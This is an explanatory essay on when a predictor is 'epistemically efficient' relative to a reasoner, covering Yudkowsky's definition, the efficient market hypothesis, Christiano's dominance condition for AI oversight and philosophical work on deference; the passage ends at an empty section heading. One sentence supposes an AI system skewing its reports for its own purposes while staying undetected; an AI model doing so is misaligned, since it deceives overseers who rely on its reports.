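# Epistemic efficiency of a predictor relative to a reasoner

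## What an efficient predictor is, and where the idea comes from

A predictor is any system that outputs an estimate or a probability for a quantity its user does not yet know, such as a weather model or a share price read as a forecast. It is epistemically efficient relative to a reasoner, within a stated domain, if that reasoner, after seeing the prediction and using everything they know, cannot tell whether it will be too high or too low. The prediction may still be badly wrong. This reasoner, which can be a person or an institution, is called the reference reasoner, and a predictor can be efficient relative to one reference reasoner but not another.

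The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He explained it on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles. LessWrong's *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, which collects some of those articles, dates the writing to about 2015 to 2017. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* describes an efficient agent, relative to you, as "one that never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". Correctly guessing a single error would not show that the agent is inefficient, because you could have done so by luck.

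His first example is a superintelligence, a machine that outperforms every human at every cognitive task, estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. The machine cannot know the exact number. But if someone announces beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high, that person must have reached this conclusion by some reasoning, which the machine could also follow and use to correct its estimate.

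The argument assumes that the machine can have the thought and that it will make the correction once it does. On the first assumption, Yudkowsky says that an efficient agent must always be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as accurately as any that a human or a human institution uses. If the truth sometimes lay among hypotheses that people could consider and the machine could not, people could out-predict it. We can stipulate both assumptions for an imagined superintelligence, but we have to show that they hold for an actual system.

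The second example is the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their share prices do move sharply, but according to Arbital, anyone who claims to reliably and repeatedly predict one-month changes of 10% is mistaken. A good trading record is weaker evidence of such an ability than it looks. Some traders make steady money by selling options, contracts that give the buyer a right to trade a share later at a fixed price. Yudkowsky advises suspecting that such a strategy will one day lose everything it has gained, since a run of small successes is what one would see before a rare, large loss.

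The definition doesn't require a superintelligence, and people disagree about how useful the idea is for arguing about superintelligence. A commenter beneath the Arbital article objects that few such arguments depend on efficiency, because neither the safety problem nor the economic value of a system changes much at the point where it becomes better than people in every way. The respondent concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but defends the idea as a short answer to anyone who expects a very capable AI to make a mistake that a human can already see. The commenter was willing to assume, as a first step, efficiency relative to an average college graduate, which is a far weaker claim than efficiency relative to all of humanity. Claims about real predictors can be narrower still, covering only one kind of question and one reference reasoner.

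### Error, bias and calibration

Suppose Helen reviews technical reports at an engineering firm and either approves each one or sends it back. Before she opens a report, a model takes it as input and outputs a probability that she will approve it. Helen is the judge, the person whose judgement the model predicts. The outcome is her verdict, whether or not the report deserved it.

The error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome, where an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. Suppose the model gives a report a 0.7 chance of approval. The error is −0.3 if Helen approves it and +0.7 if she rejects it. Every forecast other than 0 or 1 therefore has some error, which is not a fault. Bias is the average error over many cases. If the forecasts for a hundred reports average 70% and Helen approves sixty of them, the model has an upward bias of ten percentage points. A single error is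 hard to correct before Helen decides, but anyone who knows about a stable bias can subtract it from the forecasts.

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. To check this, one gathers all the reports to which the model gave about a 70% chance of approval and counts how many Helen approved. If she approved about 70% of them, the model is well calibrated at that level, and one repeats the count at 20%, 50% and so on. If she approved 70 out of 100 reports given a 70% chance, the errors (prediction minus outcome) would be −0.3 for each of the 70 approved and +0.7 for each of the 30 others. These total −21 and +21, so they cancel.

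This arithmetic also shows that "direction" in the definition has to mean the direction of the average error. When the model gives 70%, Helen will probably approve, so the forecast will probably turn out to be too low. A colleague who points this out has not found a flaw in the model, because the forecast is too high less often but by more, and the errors cancel on average. Errors are foreseeable if the reference reasoner can correctly and repeatedly state the direction of their average before the outcomes are known.

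A well-calibrated predictor can still be inefficient. Suppose that half the reports are short and half are long, and that Helen approves 90% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones. A model that gives every report a 70% chance of approval is perfectly calibrated and has zero bias over the whole pile. But a colleague who has noticed that Helen is impatient with long reports can foresee that the forecasts will be, on average, twenty points too high for long reports and twenty points too low for short ones. The forecasts are therefore inefficient relative to the colleague, but they may well be efficient relative to a newcomer who knows nothing about Helen's habits and cannot foresee these errors.

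The connection is tighter in the other direction, because poor calibration is a foreseeable error for anyone who has seen enough of the results, provided that the pattern lasts. If Helen had approved only half of the reports marked 70%, for example, anyone with that record could lower the next 70% forecast.

### The efficient market hypothesis

Yudkowsky took the word "efficient" from financial economics. Fama's survey *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), which gave the efficient market hypothesis its standard form, calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Louis Bachelier had proposed an early version of the idea in 1900, that speculation should be a fair game with an expected profit of zero, but economists ignored him for six decades. Paul Samuelson and Benoit Mandelbrot gave the idea a rigorous basis in 1965 and 1966, after other researchers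 had collected considerable evidence that share prices move much like a random process. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, estimate that economists took nearly a century to work out the basic predictions.

Fama saw at once that "fully reflect" is too vague to test. His remedy was to restate it in terms of expected values. Write $p_{t+1}$ for tomorrow's price and $\Phi_t$ for some set of information available today. The surprise in tomorrow's price is the part that today's information did not lead one to expect, and the hypothesis is that this surprise averages zero:

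$$x_{t+1} = p_{t+1} - E(p_{t+1} \mid \Phi_t), \qquad E(x_{t+1} \mid \Phi_t) = 0.$$

Here $E(\cdot \mid \Phi_t)$ means the expected value given the information in $\Phi_t$. The second equation would hold automatically for an ideal statistician, by the definition of expected value. It makes a claim about markets because its expectation is supposed to be the one that traders have built into today's price. If traders have used all the information in $\Phi_t$, no trading rule that uses only that information can be expected to earn more than the ordinary return.

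The three forms of the hypothesis differ only in what $\Phi_t$ contains. In the weak form, it contains past prices and returns, so a trader gains no advantage from studying charts of last year's prices. Econlib, an online economics reference, also includes other market indicators in this form, such as trading volume. The semi-strong form adds all obviously public information, such as annual earnings, stock splits and new issues of shares, so the price has already moved by the time an investor has read an earnings announcement. The strong form also includes information that only some group has, so a company's insiders could not profit from what they alone know.

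Fama found no important evidence against the first two forms and limited evidence against the strong one. He also called the general claim "an extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true. He divided the tests into three kinds to find the level of information at which it fails. A claim of epistemic efficiency should likewise specify the information set, which is everything the reference reasoner may use, including the prediction itself. A model of Helen might pass when the information set contains only her past verdicts but fail when it also contains what her colleagues know about her.

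Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* attributes this property of prices to competition, fairly free entry and cheap information. Ignoring interest and risk, if a share trades at 100 dollars when the available information implies an average value of 110 next month, traders who have that information will keep buying while the price is below 110, which pushes it up. At 110, they can no longer profit from the information, because the profit came from the foreseeable change in price, and none remains.

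Much can remain uncertain when the share is priced at 110 dollars. For example, a court ruling may be due that has a one in four chance of raising the price by 30 dollars and a three in four chance of lowering it by 10. A trader can then truthfully say that the price will probably fall. But as with the 70% forecast, betting on the fall would gain nothing on average, because the trader would win 10 dollars three times for every loss of 30.

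Yudkowsky's *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017) describes how much effort goes into finding mispricings in heavily traded shares. Firms pay physicists large sums to look for them, using vast historical datasets and computing clusters, and the physicists get quick feedback on their predictions. Whoever finds a systematic error of 1% stands to make something like a billion dollars, and their trades remove the error. Yudkowsky therefore dismisses an uncle's claim that he tripled his money last year through skill. The uncle more likely got lucky or took a hidden risk that has not yet led to losses.

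The analogy between a market and a predictor is loose in two ways. First, a share price is what people pay as well as a forecast. Investors who dislike risk will pay less than the expected future value, so, as Econlib notes, a fair game still allows an expected rise that compensates them. Anyone testing a market has to assume some theory of what the ordinary return should be, and Fama admits that the results depend partly on whether that assumption is right. A forecast of Helen's verdict is easier to score in this respect, since she either approves or does not. Second, the model is at a disadvantage because it has no crowd of traders to correct it, and whether anything else does so is a separate question for each predictor.

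### What the claim does not assert

An efficient predictor can make large errors. The best forecast for a fair coin toss is a 50% chance of heads, which is off by 50 percentage points however the coin lands, but nobody can say beforehand whether it is too high or too low. Similarly, Helen's verdicts may depend on how she slept. If so, a model without that information will sometimes be confidently wrong about her, but it is still efficient relative to any reasoner who also lacks it.

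Efficiency compares what the predictor has taken into account with what one particular reasoner could add, so an efficient prediction need not be close to the truth, or even the best available. A crude predictor may be efficient relative to a poorly informed reasoner. Chicago Booth blames much of the public quarrel over efficient markets on people who have never met the technical definition and understand the word in its everyday sense. Readers could similarly mistake "efficient relative to me" for praise of the predictor, when it may only reflect how little I know.

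Efficiency also implies nothing about a predictor's intentions. Yudkowsky's standard example of an efficient agent is a paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could make estimates that no one could correct while pursuing a goal that is worthless to everyone else. Efficiency does not rule out deceit either. A system might skew its reports for its own purposes and still be efficient relative to the reference reasoner, as long as that reasoner could not work out the direction of the skew.

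Yudkowsky distinguishes epistemic efficiency, which concerns beliefs, from instrumental efficiency, which concerns actions. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player. A share price cannot be instrumentally efficient relative to anyone, because it does not choose between strategies.

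### Why anyone wants a model of the reviewer

People who design methods for overseeing AI systems would like something close to the model of Helen because human judgement is slow and costly. If Helen needs forty minutes for a report, she would need more than three working years to read the ten thousand drafts that an AI system might produce in training. A model of her could score them in an afternoon. Developers of language models already work in roughly this way. They collect ratings or comparisons from people, train a reward model to predict how people would rate an output, and then use its scores where new human ratings would be too expensive. A model of Helen could also pick out the few reports that she most needs to see. More ambitiously, it might predict her reflective judgement, the verdict she would reach after a week's thought and a talk with a specialist, which is even more expensive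 to obtain directly. Oversight proposals vary a good deal in how efficient they need such a model to be.

People are hard to predict, though, and a predictor may become efficient about them only late. A commenter on Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says that the safety problems Yudkowsky describes are often hard precisely for machines that are not yet epistemically efficient, "especially concerning predictions about human behavior".

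## Stating the claim precisely

One can read Yudkowsky's definition as a claim about the errors that actually occur or about the errors that the reasoner expects. Both readings have a precise form, and the same predictor can be efficient under one but not the other.

### The frequency version and the subjective version

Write $Y$ for the outcome, $P$ for the prediction and $I$ for the reference reasoner's information set, which includes $P$. On the frequency version, the predictor is efficient relative to the reasoner if

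$$E(Y - P \mid I) = 0.$$

Here $E$ is an average over the actual cases in the stated domain. Outcome minus prediction is the error with its sign reversed, which doesn't affect whether the average is zero. The condition "given $I$" means that the average must be zero within every group of cases that the reasoner could pick out using what they know. For Helen's colleague, one such group is the long reports that the model marked 70%.

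Because $P$ belongs to $I$, the equation also implies that $E(Y \mid I) = P$. The best estimate one could form from everything the reasoner has, including the prediction, is the prediction. If the reasoner knows nothing about a case except the prediction, this reduces to $E(Y \mid P) = P$, which is calibration. A larger information set makes the claim stronger, and a predictor that is efficient relative to one person is also efficient relative to anyone who sees the prediction and otherwise knows only part of what that person knows. The equation covers anything one could work out from $I$ in unlimited time, so a claim about a real person must limit how much reasoning they can do.

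The subjective version replaces the observed averages with the reasoner's own expectations. Write $E_R$ for those expectations and $K$ for everything the reasoner knows besides the prediction. The predictor is efficient if, for every value $p$ that it might output,

$$E_R(Y \mid P = p, K) = p.$$

When the reasoner learns that the model's estimate is 0.7, their own estimate becomes 0.7, whatever it was before. This is called deference.

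Someone who is sure that the frequency version holds relative to them, and who regards the present case as an ordinary member of the domain, has to defer. If they expected an outcome above $p$, they would be predicting the direction of an error that they believe averages zero. But deference doesn't make a predictor efficient in the frequency sense. A newcomer at Helen's firm might adopt every forecast because he respects the software, even though an unread record in his inbox shows that its 70% forecasts come true half the time.

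A predictor can also fail the subjective version while satisfying the other. Suppose a colleague is convinced that Helen rejects any report with "provisional" in its title, so he expects the model's forecasts for those reports to be too high. In fact she ignores the word, and the forecasts are right on average. On the subjective version, the model is inefficient relative to him because he is mistaken, and no predictor could be efficient relative to someone who held to his mistakes stubbornly enough. "Foresee" therefore has to mean foresee correctly, which is why Arbital specifies a "real error".

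To the crank, though, a wrong forecast of an error feels just like a correct one. The claim should be stated in its frequency version, and "efficient" has that sense from here on. The subjective version describes what someone who accepts the claim does.

### A more accurate predictor can still make foreseeable errors

Suppose that Helen also gives each report a mark, and let $Y$ be the difference between that mark and her usual one. Let $Y = A + B$, where $A$ depends on the report and $B$ depends on what sort of morning she has had. $A$ and $B$ are independent and average zero, with variances of 9 and 1 respectively. The model computes $A$ from the report. A colleague who shares her office has not read the report and knows only $B$.

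The model's best prediction is $A$. It misses by $B$, so its mean squared error is 1. The colleague's best prediction on his own is $B$, which misses by $A$ and has a mean squared error of 9. The model is far more accurate, but the colleague can predict its error exactly, because prediction minus outcome is $-B$ and he knows $B$ before the model outputs anything. Suppose the report is worth four points above the usual mark and Helen's bad morning lowers the mark by one. The model predicts +4, the colleague alone would guess −1, and the actual mark is +3. Once the colleague sees the model's +4, he subtracts one and correctly predicts +3.

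As with the long and short reports, a calibration check would not reveal this, because $E(Y \mid P) = P$ here. The model is therefore efficient relative to a newcomer who sees only the predictions.

The implication does hold in the other direction. If a predictor is efficient relative to the colleague, then its prediction is already the best estimate that anyone could form from what he knows, and nothing he comes up with can have a lower mean squared error. To see how much room there is for improvement, write $\hat{Y}$ for $E(Y \mid I)$, the best estimate from the reasoner's information. Then

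$$E[(Y-P)^2] = E[(Y-\hat{Y})^2] + E[(\hat{Y}-P)^2].$$

The first term on the right is the error that would remain after the reasoner had corrected the prediction as well as possible. The second is the error the reasoner could remove, and it is zero exactly when the predictor is efficient. For the model, the equation is 1 = 0 + 1 relative to the colleague and 1 = 1 + 0 relative to the newcomer. A comparison of accuracy uses only the left-hand side, which is 1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

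Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, argue that a trader can profit systematically from a market whose prices are more accurate than the trader's own estimates. A market maker has to quote a price at which others may buy or sell, while a trader only has to judge whether the true value is above or below that price. In one of their examples, a share is worth 10 dollars, the market maker prices it at 9 and the trader values it at 15. The trader's error is five times the market maker's, but the trader buys at 9 and gains a dollar on average.

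For this to work, the trader's mistakes must differ from the market's. A trader whose estimates always match the price never finds anything to buy. Hubáček and Šír therefore propose training a trading model so that its errors correlate less with the market's, even if this makes it less accurate, and they report a demonstration on real market data. The effect also appears in Helen's marks if we treat the model's prediction as the price of a contract that pays $Y$. Suppose $A$ and $B$ follow bell curves. If the colleague buys whenever his own poor estimate is above the price and sells whenever it is below, he gains about 0.25 points per contract. If he instead trades only on whether $B$ is positive or negative, he gains about 0.80.

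His stakes have to be modest, because he can know the direction of an error without knowing its size. Hubáček and Šír contrast fixed stakes with the Kelly strategy, which sets each bet according to the bettor's own probabilities to make wealth grow as fast as possible. Suppose the home team has a 50% chance of winning, and the bookmaker puts it at 30% and the bettor at 70%, so they are equally wrong. The Kelly bettor's wealth doesn't grow over the long run, whereas someone who puts the same small stake on the home team each time earns about 67 cents per dollar staked.

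Part of their argument uses a weaker notion of an unbiased price than efficiency does. They assume that, among shares with the same true value, prices are right on average. Suppose that shares are equally likely to be worth 9 or 11 dollars, and that the price is equally likely to be a dollar too high or too low. This meets their assumption, but every share priced at 12 dollars is worth 11, so anyone who understands the pattern can foresee that this price is too high. The frequency version instead conditions on the prediction, because the reasoner can see it but can't see the true value.

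The difference affects one of their most striking results. They find that when a true value, a price and a trader's estimate are all random and unrelated, the trader picks the profitable side two times in three. They attribute this entirely to the trader's freedom to move second, but it also depends on the prices being badly calibrated, since a random price near the top of the range is nearly always too high. A random estimate would earn nothing on average against a calibrated price. The colleague profits from a calibrated price only because he knows something the price doesn't reflect.

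### Christiano's dominance condition

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano arrived at a related condition while trying to define what it would take for a question-answering system, such as a large team of people, to be better informed than a simpler computation. No system could meet a requirement to be more accurate about every quantity, because even a person who learns a true fact will move in the wrong direction on some questions. For example, learning that Helen praised a report's summary should make someone more confident that she will approve the report, but sometimes she then rejects it.

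Christiano instead compares two sets of beliefs from the standpoint of a third. He says that $\mathbb{E}^1$ dominates $\mathbb{E}^2$ with respect to $\mathbb{E}$ if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every "nice" property $\Phi$,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)] = \mathbb{E}[\,\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)].$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

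- $X$ is any quantity that stays within fixed limits, such as 1 if Helen approves a report and 0 if she rejects it.
- $\mathbb{E}^1$ is the set of estimates held by the supposedly better-informed party, and $\mathbb{E}^1[X]$ is its estimate of $X$. In a claim of efficiency, this is the predictor.
- $\mathbb{E}^2$ is the set of estimates held by the other party, which corresponds to the reference reasoner. If that party is a program that doesn't state any beliefs, one has to infer them. For instance, one might assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out from its moves which positions it rates as good.
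- $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expectations of the evaluator, the person who makes the comparison. The evaluator may be unsure about $X$ and about what the other two estimate.
- $\Phi$ is a piece of information about the two sets of estimates, such as "$\mathbb{E}^1$ puts $X$ near 0.7 and $\mathbb{E}^2$ puts it near 0.2". "Nice" means that the property is simple to define and "open in the product topology", which roughly means that whenever it holds, one can confirm it by looking at finitely many of the estimates, each to limited precision.

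The left-hand side is what the evaluator expects $X$ to be after learning $\Phi$. The right-hand side is what the evaluator then expects $\mathbb{E}^1$'s estimate of $X$ to be. So an evaluator who learns that $\mathbb{E}^1$'s estimate is about 0.7 and $\mathbb{E}^2$'s is about 0.2 will expect $X$ to be about 0.7. The equation must hold for every $\Phi$, so nothing the evaluator could learn about what $\mathbb{E}^2$ believes, on this question or any other, would be a reason to correct $\mathbb{E}^1$.

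Moving both terms to one side gives $\mathbb{E}[X - \mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi] = 0$. This has the same form as the frequency version, with the evaluator's expectations in place of the observed averages and $\Phi$ in place of the information set. Christiano says in the comments that if a program tried to exploit a predictable flaw in such a system's reasoning, the system would know about the flaw. A commenter recognised this as Yudkowsky's epistemic efficiency.

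Dominance depends on who is evaluating, which Christiano defends. People worry about AI safety because they expect something bad to happen, so he thinks a method that removes the grounds for that expectation has dealt with the motivating problem, though bad things may still happen. Dominance also depends on how the estimates were produced. If two programs output identical numbers, one after a great deal of work and the other because someone typed in a lucky guess, the evaluator could reasonably trust only the first. Christiano is less sure what to do when $X$ depends on $\mathbb{E}^1$'s own behaviour. For example, if $X$ equals 1 whenever $\mathbb{E}^1$ estimates it below one half, and 0 otherwise, every estimate is wrong.

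One commenter objected that the condition fails for a trivial reason. Suppose the evaluator has just thought of a whole number from 1 to 10, and it is 7. The best that $\mathbb{E}^1$ can do is 5.5. The left-hand side is then 7 and the right-hand side 5.5, however well informed $\mathbb{E}^1$ is about everything else. The commenter suggested replacing the condition with

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \mathbb{E}^1[X]] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid \mathbb{E}^1[X], \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)].$$

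Under this proposal, the evaluator no longer has to agree with $\mathbb{E}^1$. Once the evaluator knows $\mathbb{E}^1$'s estimate of $X$, further facts about the two sets of beliefs must not change the evaluator's own estimate. The secret number is not a counterexample, because both sides equal 7.

Christiano agreed that his condition requires $\mathbb{E}^1$ to know every fact that the evaluator knows, and that it would be good to relax this requirement, but he showed that the replacement has the same problem. Let $Y$ now be a bit that the evaluator knows and $\mathbb{E}^1$ doesn't. Let $Z[0]$ and $Z[1]$ be two hard-to-estimate quantities that $\mathbb{E}^1$ and $\mathbb{E}^2$ both know and the evaluator doesn't. Define $X = Z[Y]$, so the bit determines which of the two quantities $X$ equals.

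For example, if the bit is 1, $Z[0]$ is 10 and $Z[1]$ is 90, then $\mathbb{E}^1$ estimates $X$ at 50 because it doesn't determine which of the two $X$ equals. An evaluator who learns only this estimate, and had no reason to think either quantity larger, also expects 50. But if the evaluator then learns that $\mathbb{E}^1$ estimates $Z[1]$ at about 90, the evaluator's expectation rises to 90. Because this extra information changes the expectation, the replacement condition fails as well, even though $\mathbb{E}^2$ contains no information here that $\mathbb{E}^1$ lacks.

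Another way around the difficulty is to evaluate from the standpoint of someone who knows less. A commenter asked why anyone should trust a standpoint less informed than their own. One answer in the discussion was that learning you would expect good results from an AI if you knew little chemistry should be reassuring on the whole, though the AI might still cause a chemical accident that a chemist would have foreseen. Christiano hopes for a better definition that refers directly to justified belief and needs no evaluator. He says that philosophers have worked on very similar problems at length without making enough progress for his purposes.

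### Deference to experts

The subjective version has a longer history in philosophy, where an "expert" is anything whose probabilities one ought to adopt, including the objective chances. If you know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should normally be 50% confident that it will. This link between chance and belief is called the Principal Principle, and it is the subject of Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004). *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) uses the name Reflection for the general rule that if you suppose the expert has certain opinions, you should share them under that supposition. It counts Haim Gaifman's 1988 work among the principles with this structure. The subjective version of efficiency is Reflection restricted to a domain.

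Reflection breaks down when experts are modest, that is, not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Suppose there are two possible situations, A and B. In A, the expert is 70% confident of being in A. In B, the expert is only 40% confident of being in A. If you learn that the expert's confidence is 70%, you can tell that you are in A, so you should be certain of it rather than 70% confident, because learning the expert's opinion told you something the expert had not taken into account. The same difficulty can arise with chances. Hall argues against the view, which Lewis's work had persuaded many philosophers to accept, that anyone who reduces chances to other facts about the world must modify the Principal Principle to avoid contradiction, and that this is a serious drawback.

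Dorst and colleagues propose a weaker test, which they call Value. You defer to an expert if, whatever decision you might face, you would rather have it made using the expert's probabilities than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust. Write $E_\pi$ for your expectations and $E(X)$ for the expert's estimate of a quantity $X$. For every $X$ and every threshold $t$,

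$$E_\pi(X \mid E(X) \geq t) \geq t.$$

If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least $t$, your estimate should be at least $t$ too. Your estimate may be higher than the expert's.

This leaves room for foreseeable errors. In an example adapted from theirs, Helen approves half of all reports, and a model gives a 90% chance of approval to every report she will approve and 20% to every report she will reject. A manager who would otherwise say 50% each time should defer to the model, because its forecasts are always closer to the truth. But once the manager knows the pattern, they can see that every 90% forecast is ten points too low and every 20% forecast is twenty points too high. So a manager can be right to prefer the model's judgment to their own even when the model is inefficient relative to them.

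Reflection can also be weakened too much. Under New Reflection, a popular variant, you adopt the opinions that the expert would have on learning what the expert's opinions are. Dorst and colleagues show that this allows deference to someone who is always wrong. In their example, there are two possibilities, and the expert always gives 80% to the false one. If told this opinion, the expert would work out the truth, so New Reflection is satisfied. But if you let this expert choose sides in an even bet, you would lose every time.

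Most deference is limited to some subject. Dorst and colleagues point out that you defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. On a limited subject, Value can hold without Reflection even when the expert isn't modest. *Local Trust*, a LessWrong post, describes a forecaster, Alice, who is better than you at predicting the weather but overconfident. When she says 75%, your best estimate is 70%. You would still let her make any decision for you if you had to choose before hearing her forecast.

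That can hold even for a bet that is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%, although Alice will take it when the real chance is 70%. Suppose she also says 95% equally often and is right to. Then the average chance of rain on the days she takes the bet is 82.5%, and her good bets outweigh her bad ones. You would do better still by correcting her forecast to 70% on the days when that is the real chance.

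Dorst and colleagues also construct a case in which you defer to an expert on every yes-or-no question, including conditional ones, but not on a sum of money. You give three possible situations probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet pays 29, −3 and −13 in them respectively. The expert will value the bet at 0.3 or more, whatever they turn out to believe. You value it at −0.26, and knowing that the expert disagrees doesn't change your mind, because you knew that already. So checking that you trust a predictor's probabilities doesn't establish that you trust its estimates of costs or marks, and anyone claiming efficiency should specify which quantities the claim covers.

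### Does superintelligence imply efficiency?

A commenter on Arbital offers a short proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task. The commenter assumes that an AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about. The commenter also assumes that predicting the errors left in one's own predictions is a task like any other, so a superintelligence is by definition better at it than humans. If a human could predict an error in the superintelligence's predictions, the superintelligence could predict it too. It would then know that it was biased, which contradicts the first assumption.

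The example of Helen's marks shows where this goes wrong. A superintelligence in the model's place, with full access to the report but none to Helen's morning, would still have an error of $-B$, and the colleague would still know its value. No amount of thought about $A$ would help, because $A$ and $B$ are independent.

The commenter could reply that a machine which loses to the colleague at this task is not a superintelligence. By that definition, anybody could prevent a machine from being superintelligent by tossing a coin and looking at the result in private, because the machine would have to say 50% and the person would know whether that was too high or too low. A more useful definition compares performance on the same information. It supports the narrower conclusion that a superintelligence that corrects its known biases is efficient relative to people who know nothing relevant that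 it doesn't. That may include a great many people, since a very capable system could often work out a supposedly private fact from indirect evidence, such as the tone of Helen's first email of the day.

Being better at a task usually means being better on average, which leaves another gap. The model predicts marks better than the colleague on average, but it misses the one thing he sees. Likewise, a machine could predict its own errors better than people do overall and still miss some that a particular person would catch. The proof requires the machine to have access to whatever information and reasoning the human used, and a higher average score doesn't guarantee that.

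The simplest way to make a predictor efficient relative to a reasoner is to give it the reasoner's information. If the colleague reports $B$, the model can predict $A + B$ without error. More generally, let $J$ be the predictor's information after the reasoner has shared everything relevant, and let the new prediction be $P' = E(Y \mid J)$. Since $J$ includes everything relevant that the reasoner knows, $E(Y - P' \mid I, P') = 0$, so the new prediction is efficient relative to that reasoner. The same fix works in Christiano's example. Once $\mathbb{E}^1$ is given that the secret bit is 1, its estimate of $X$ is 90, which matches the evaluator's.

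This separates deferring to someone because they have more information from deferring to them because they are better at judging what information implies. The colleague can't adopt the model's original prediction, because he has information that it lacks. But he can still rely on its judgement by asking what it would predict if Helen had had a bad morning, and adopting that answer.

The repaired claim holds only if people report honestly and the predictor accepts their reports and draws the right conclusions from them. If the colleague says that Helen is in a good mood when $B$ is −1, and the model takes $B$ to be +1, its prediction will be two points too high and he will know it. People also can't always say what they know. Christiano raises a version of this problem when he considers restricting a person to short inputs, which would keep the person from using know-how that depends on seeing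 a large amount of material at once. Similarly, a colleague of twenty years may be able to tell from the way Helen turns the pages that she is about to reject a report, but not be able to describe what he has noticed. Unless the model can watch her too, it will remain inefficient relative to him.

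## Choosing the reference reasoner

Suppose Omar approves or rejects each answer that an AI system drafts to customers' questions. A predictor gives each of 1,000 answers a 70% chance of approval, and Omar approves 700 of them. Someone who sees only the forecasts can't foresee any errors, because the forecasts are all the same and right on average. But Omar likes thorough answers. He approves 400 of the 500 long ones (80%) and 300 of the 500 short ones (60%). Someone who sees how long each answer is and knows Omar's taste can foresee that the forecasts will be ten percentage points too low for long answers and ten too high for short ones.

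We can't say whether a predictor is efficient until we have named a reasoner. Economists left the reasoner vague for a long time. *The Profitability of Technical Analysis* (Park and Irwin, 2004) quotes two early statements of the efficient market hypothesis. Working wrote in 1949 that market expectations must have been defective if it was possible to predict price changes "under any given combination of circumstances", which seems to allow any reasoner. Samuelson wrote in 1965 that the market has allowed for the future "as much as is humanly possible", without specifying which humans or how much effort they had made. Fama's definition refers to "available" information but, as *A Theory of Market Efficiency* (2017) points out, doesn't specify which information counts as available.

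### Information, computing power and models

What a reasoner can foresee depends on its information, its computing power and the models it would think of trying. In the example, the relevant information is the length of each answer and a record of Omar's past verdicts. Without the record, a reasoner could see that an answer is long but would not know whether Omar favours long answers.

To see how computing power matters, suppose instead that Omar wants long answers to technical questions and short answers to simple ones. There are 250 answers for each combination of length and question type. He approves 90% of them when the length suits the question and 50% when it doesn't. His approval rate is then 70% for long answers, short answers, technical questions and simple questions alike. Anyone who checks one feature at a time will find nothing wrong with a 70% forecast, although it is twenty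 points off for every answer. Finding the errors requires checking features in pairs. With twenty yes-or-no features, there are 190 pairs to check, 1,140 sets of three and 184,756 sets of ten.

A reasoner can also have all the information and computing power it needs and still miss an error. For example, Omar may dislike answers that open with an apology. A colleague with every answer, every past verdict and a fast computer could test this in seconds, but only if they think of it.

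Timmermann and Granger (2004), in *Efficient market hypothesis and forecasting*, include all three limits in their definition of an efficient market, which is relative to an information set, a set of search technologies and a set of forecasting models. Search technologies are ways of choosing among the models, and computing power determines which ones are practical. The market is efficient if nobody can make an economic profit by trading on forecasts from these models, chosen with these search technologies and using only this information. By contrast, a definition quoted in *A Modern Approach to the Efficient-Market Hypothesis* (2013) limits only the information people trade on.

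Kahra, Schadewitz and Blevins (2005), in *Chasing Trends down Wall Street*, give the formal condition. For each available model $m_{it}$,

$$E\left[f_t\{R^*_{t+1},\; m_{it}(z_t;\hat\theta_t),\; c_t\} \mid \Omega_t\right] = 0.$$

Here $\Omega_t$ is the information set, $z_t$ is the data the trader feeds into the model, and $\hat\theta_t$ are the parameters the trader has estimated from past data. $R^*_{t+1}$ is the next return, adjusted for risk, and $c_t$ is the cost of trading. The function $f_t$ represents the trades possible at the time, so the equation means that trading on the model's forecast has an expected profit of zero.

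A claim about Omar's predictor can take a similar form without the risk adjustment and trading costs. Let $m$ be a rule that outputs +1 when it implies that a forecast is too low, −1 when it implies that the forecast is too high, and 0 otherwise. With $Y$ for the outcome, $P$ for the prediction and $z$ for what the reasoner can see, the predictor is efficient relative to the reasoner if

$$E[(Y-P)\,m(z)] \leq 0$$

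for every rule $m$ that the reasoner could find and apply. A rule that outputs +1 for long answers and −1 for short ones scores 0.1 in the original example, so the predictor fails relative to anyone who could find that rule. A rule that uses only the forecast scores zero, because the forecast never varies. If we let $m$ be any function of the reasoner's information, however hard to compute, the condition becomes equivalent to the frequency version of efficiency. Restricting the rules is a way of stating the claim for a reasoner with limited time and imagination.

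The set of available models changes over time. A model that nobody has discovered isn't in the set, so the market can be efficient in Timmermann and Granger's sense even if that model would have made money. They acknowledge that a new forecasting method may be profitable for a "honeymoon" period before it becomes widely known. When only one trader has a model, Kahra and colleagues compare it to private information.

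The paper also tests its own trading rule, based on the idea that prices absorb some news slowly, on daily values of the S&P 500. The rule did poorly before the 1960s, which the paper attributes to the estimation method. From the early 1960s until about 1980 the rule beat holding the index, but it did not afterwards. Traders may have discovered the pattern, or the market may have changed in a way that the model couldn't represent. A claim of efficiency should therefore include a date, since forecasts that are efficient relative to one decade's methods might not be efficient relative to the next decade's.

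### Markets that are efficient only for weaker traders

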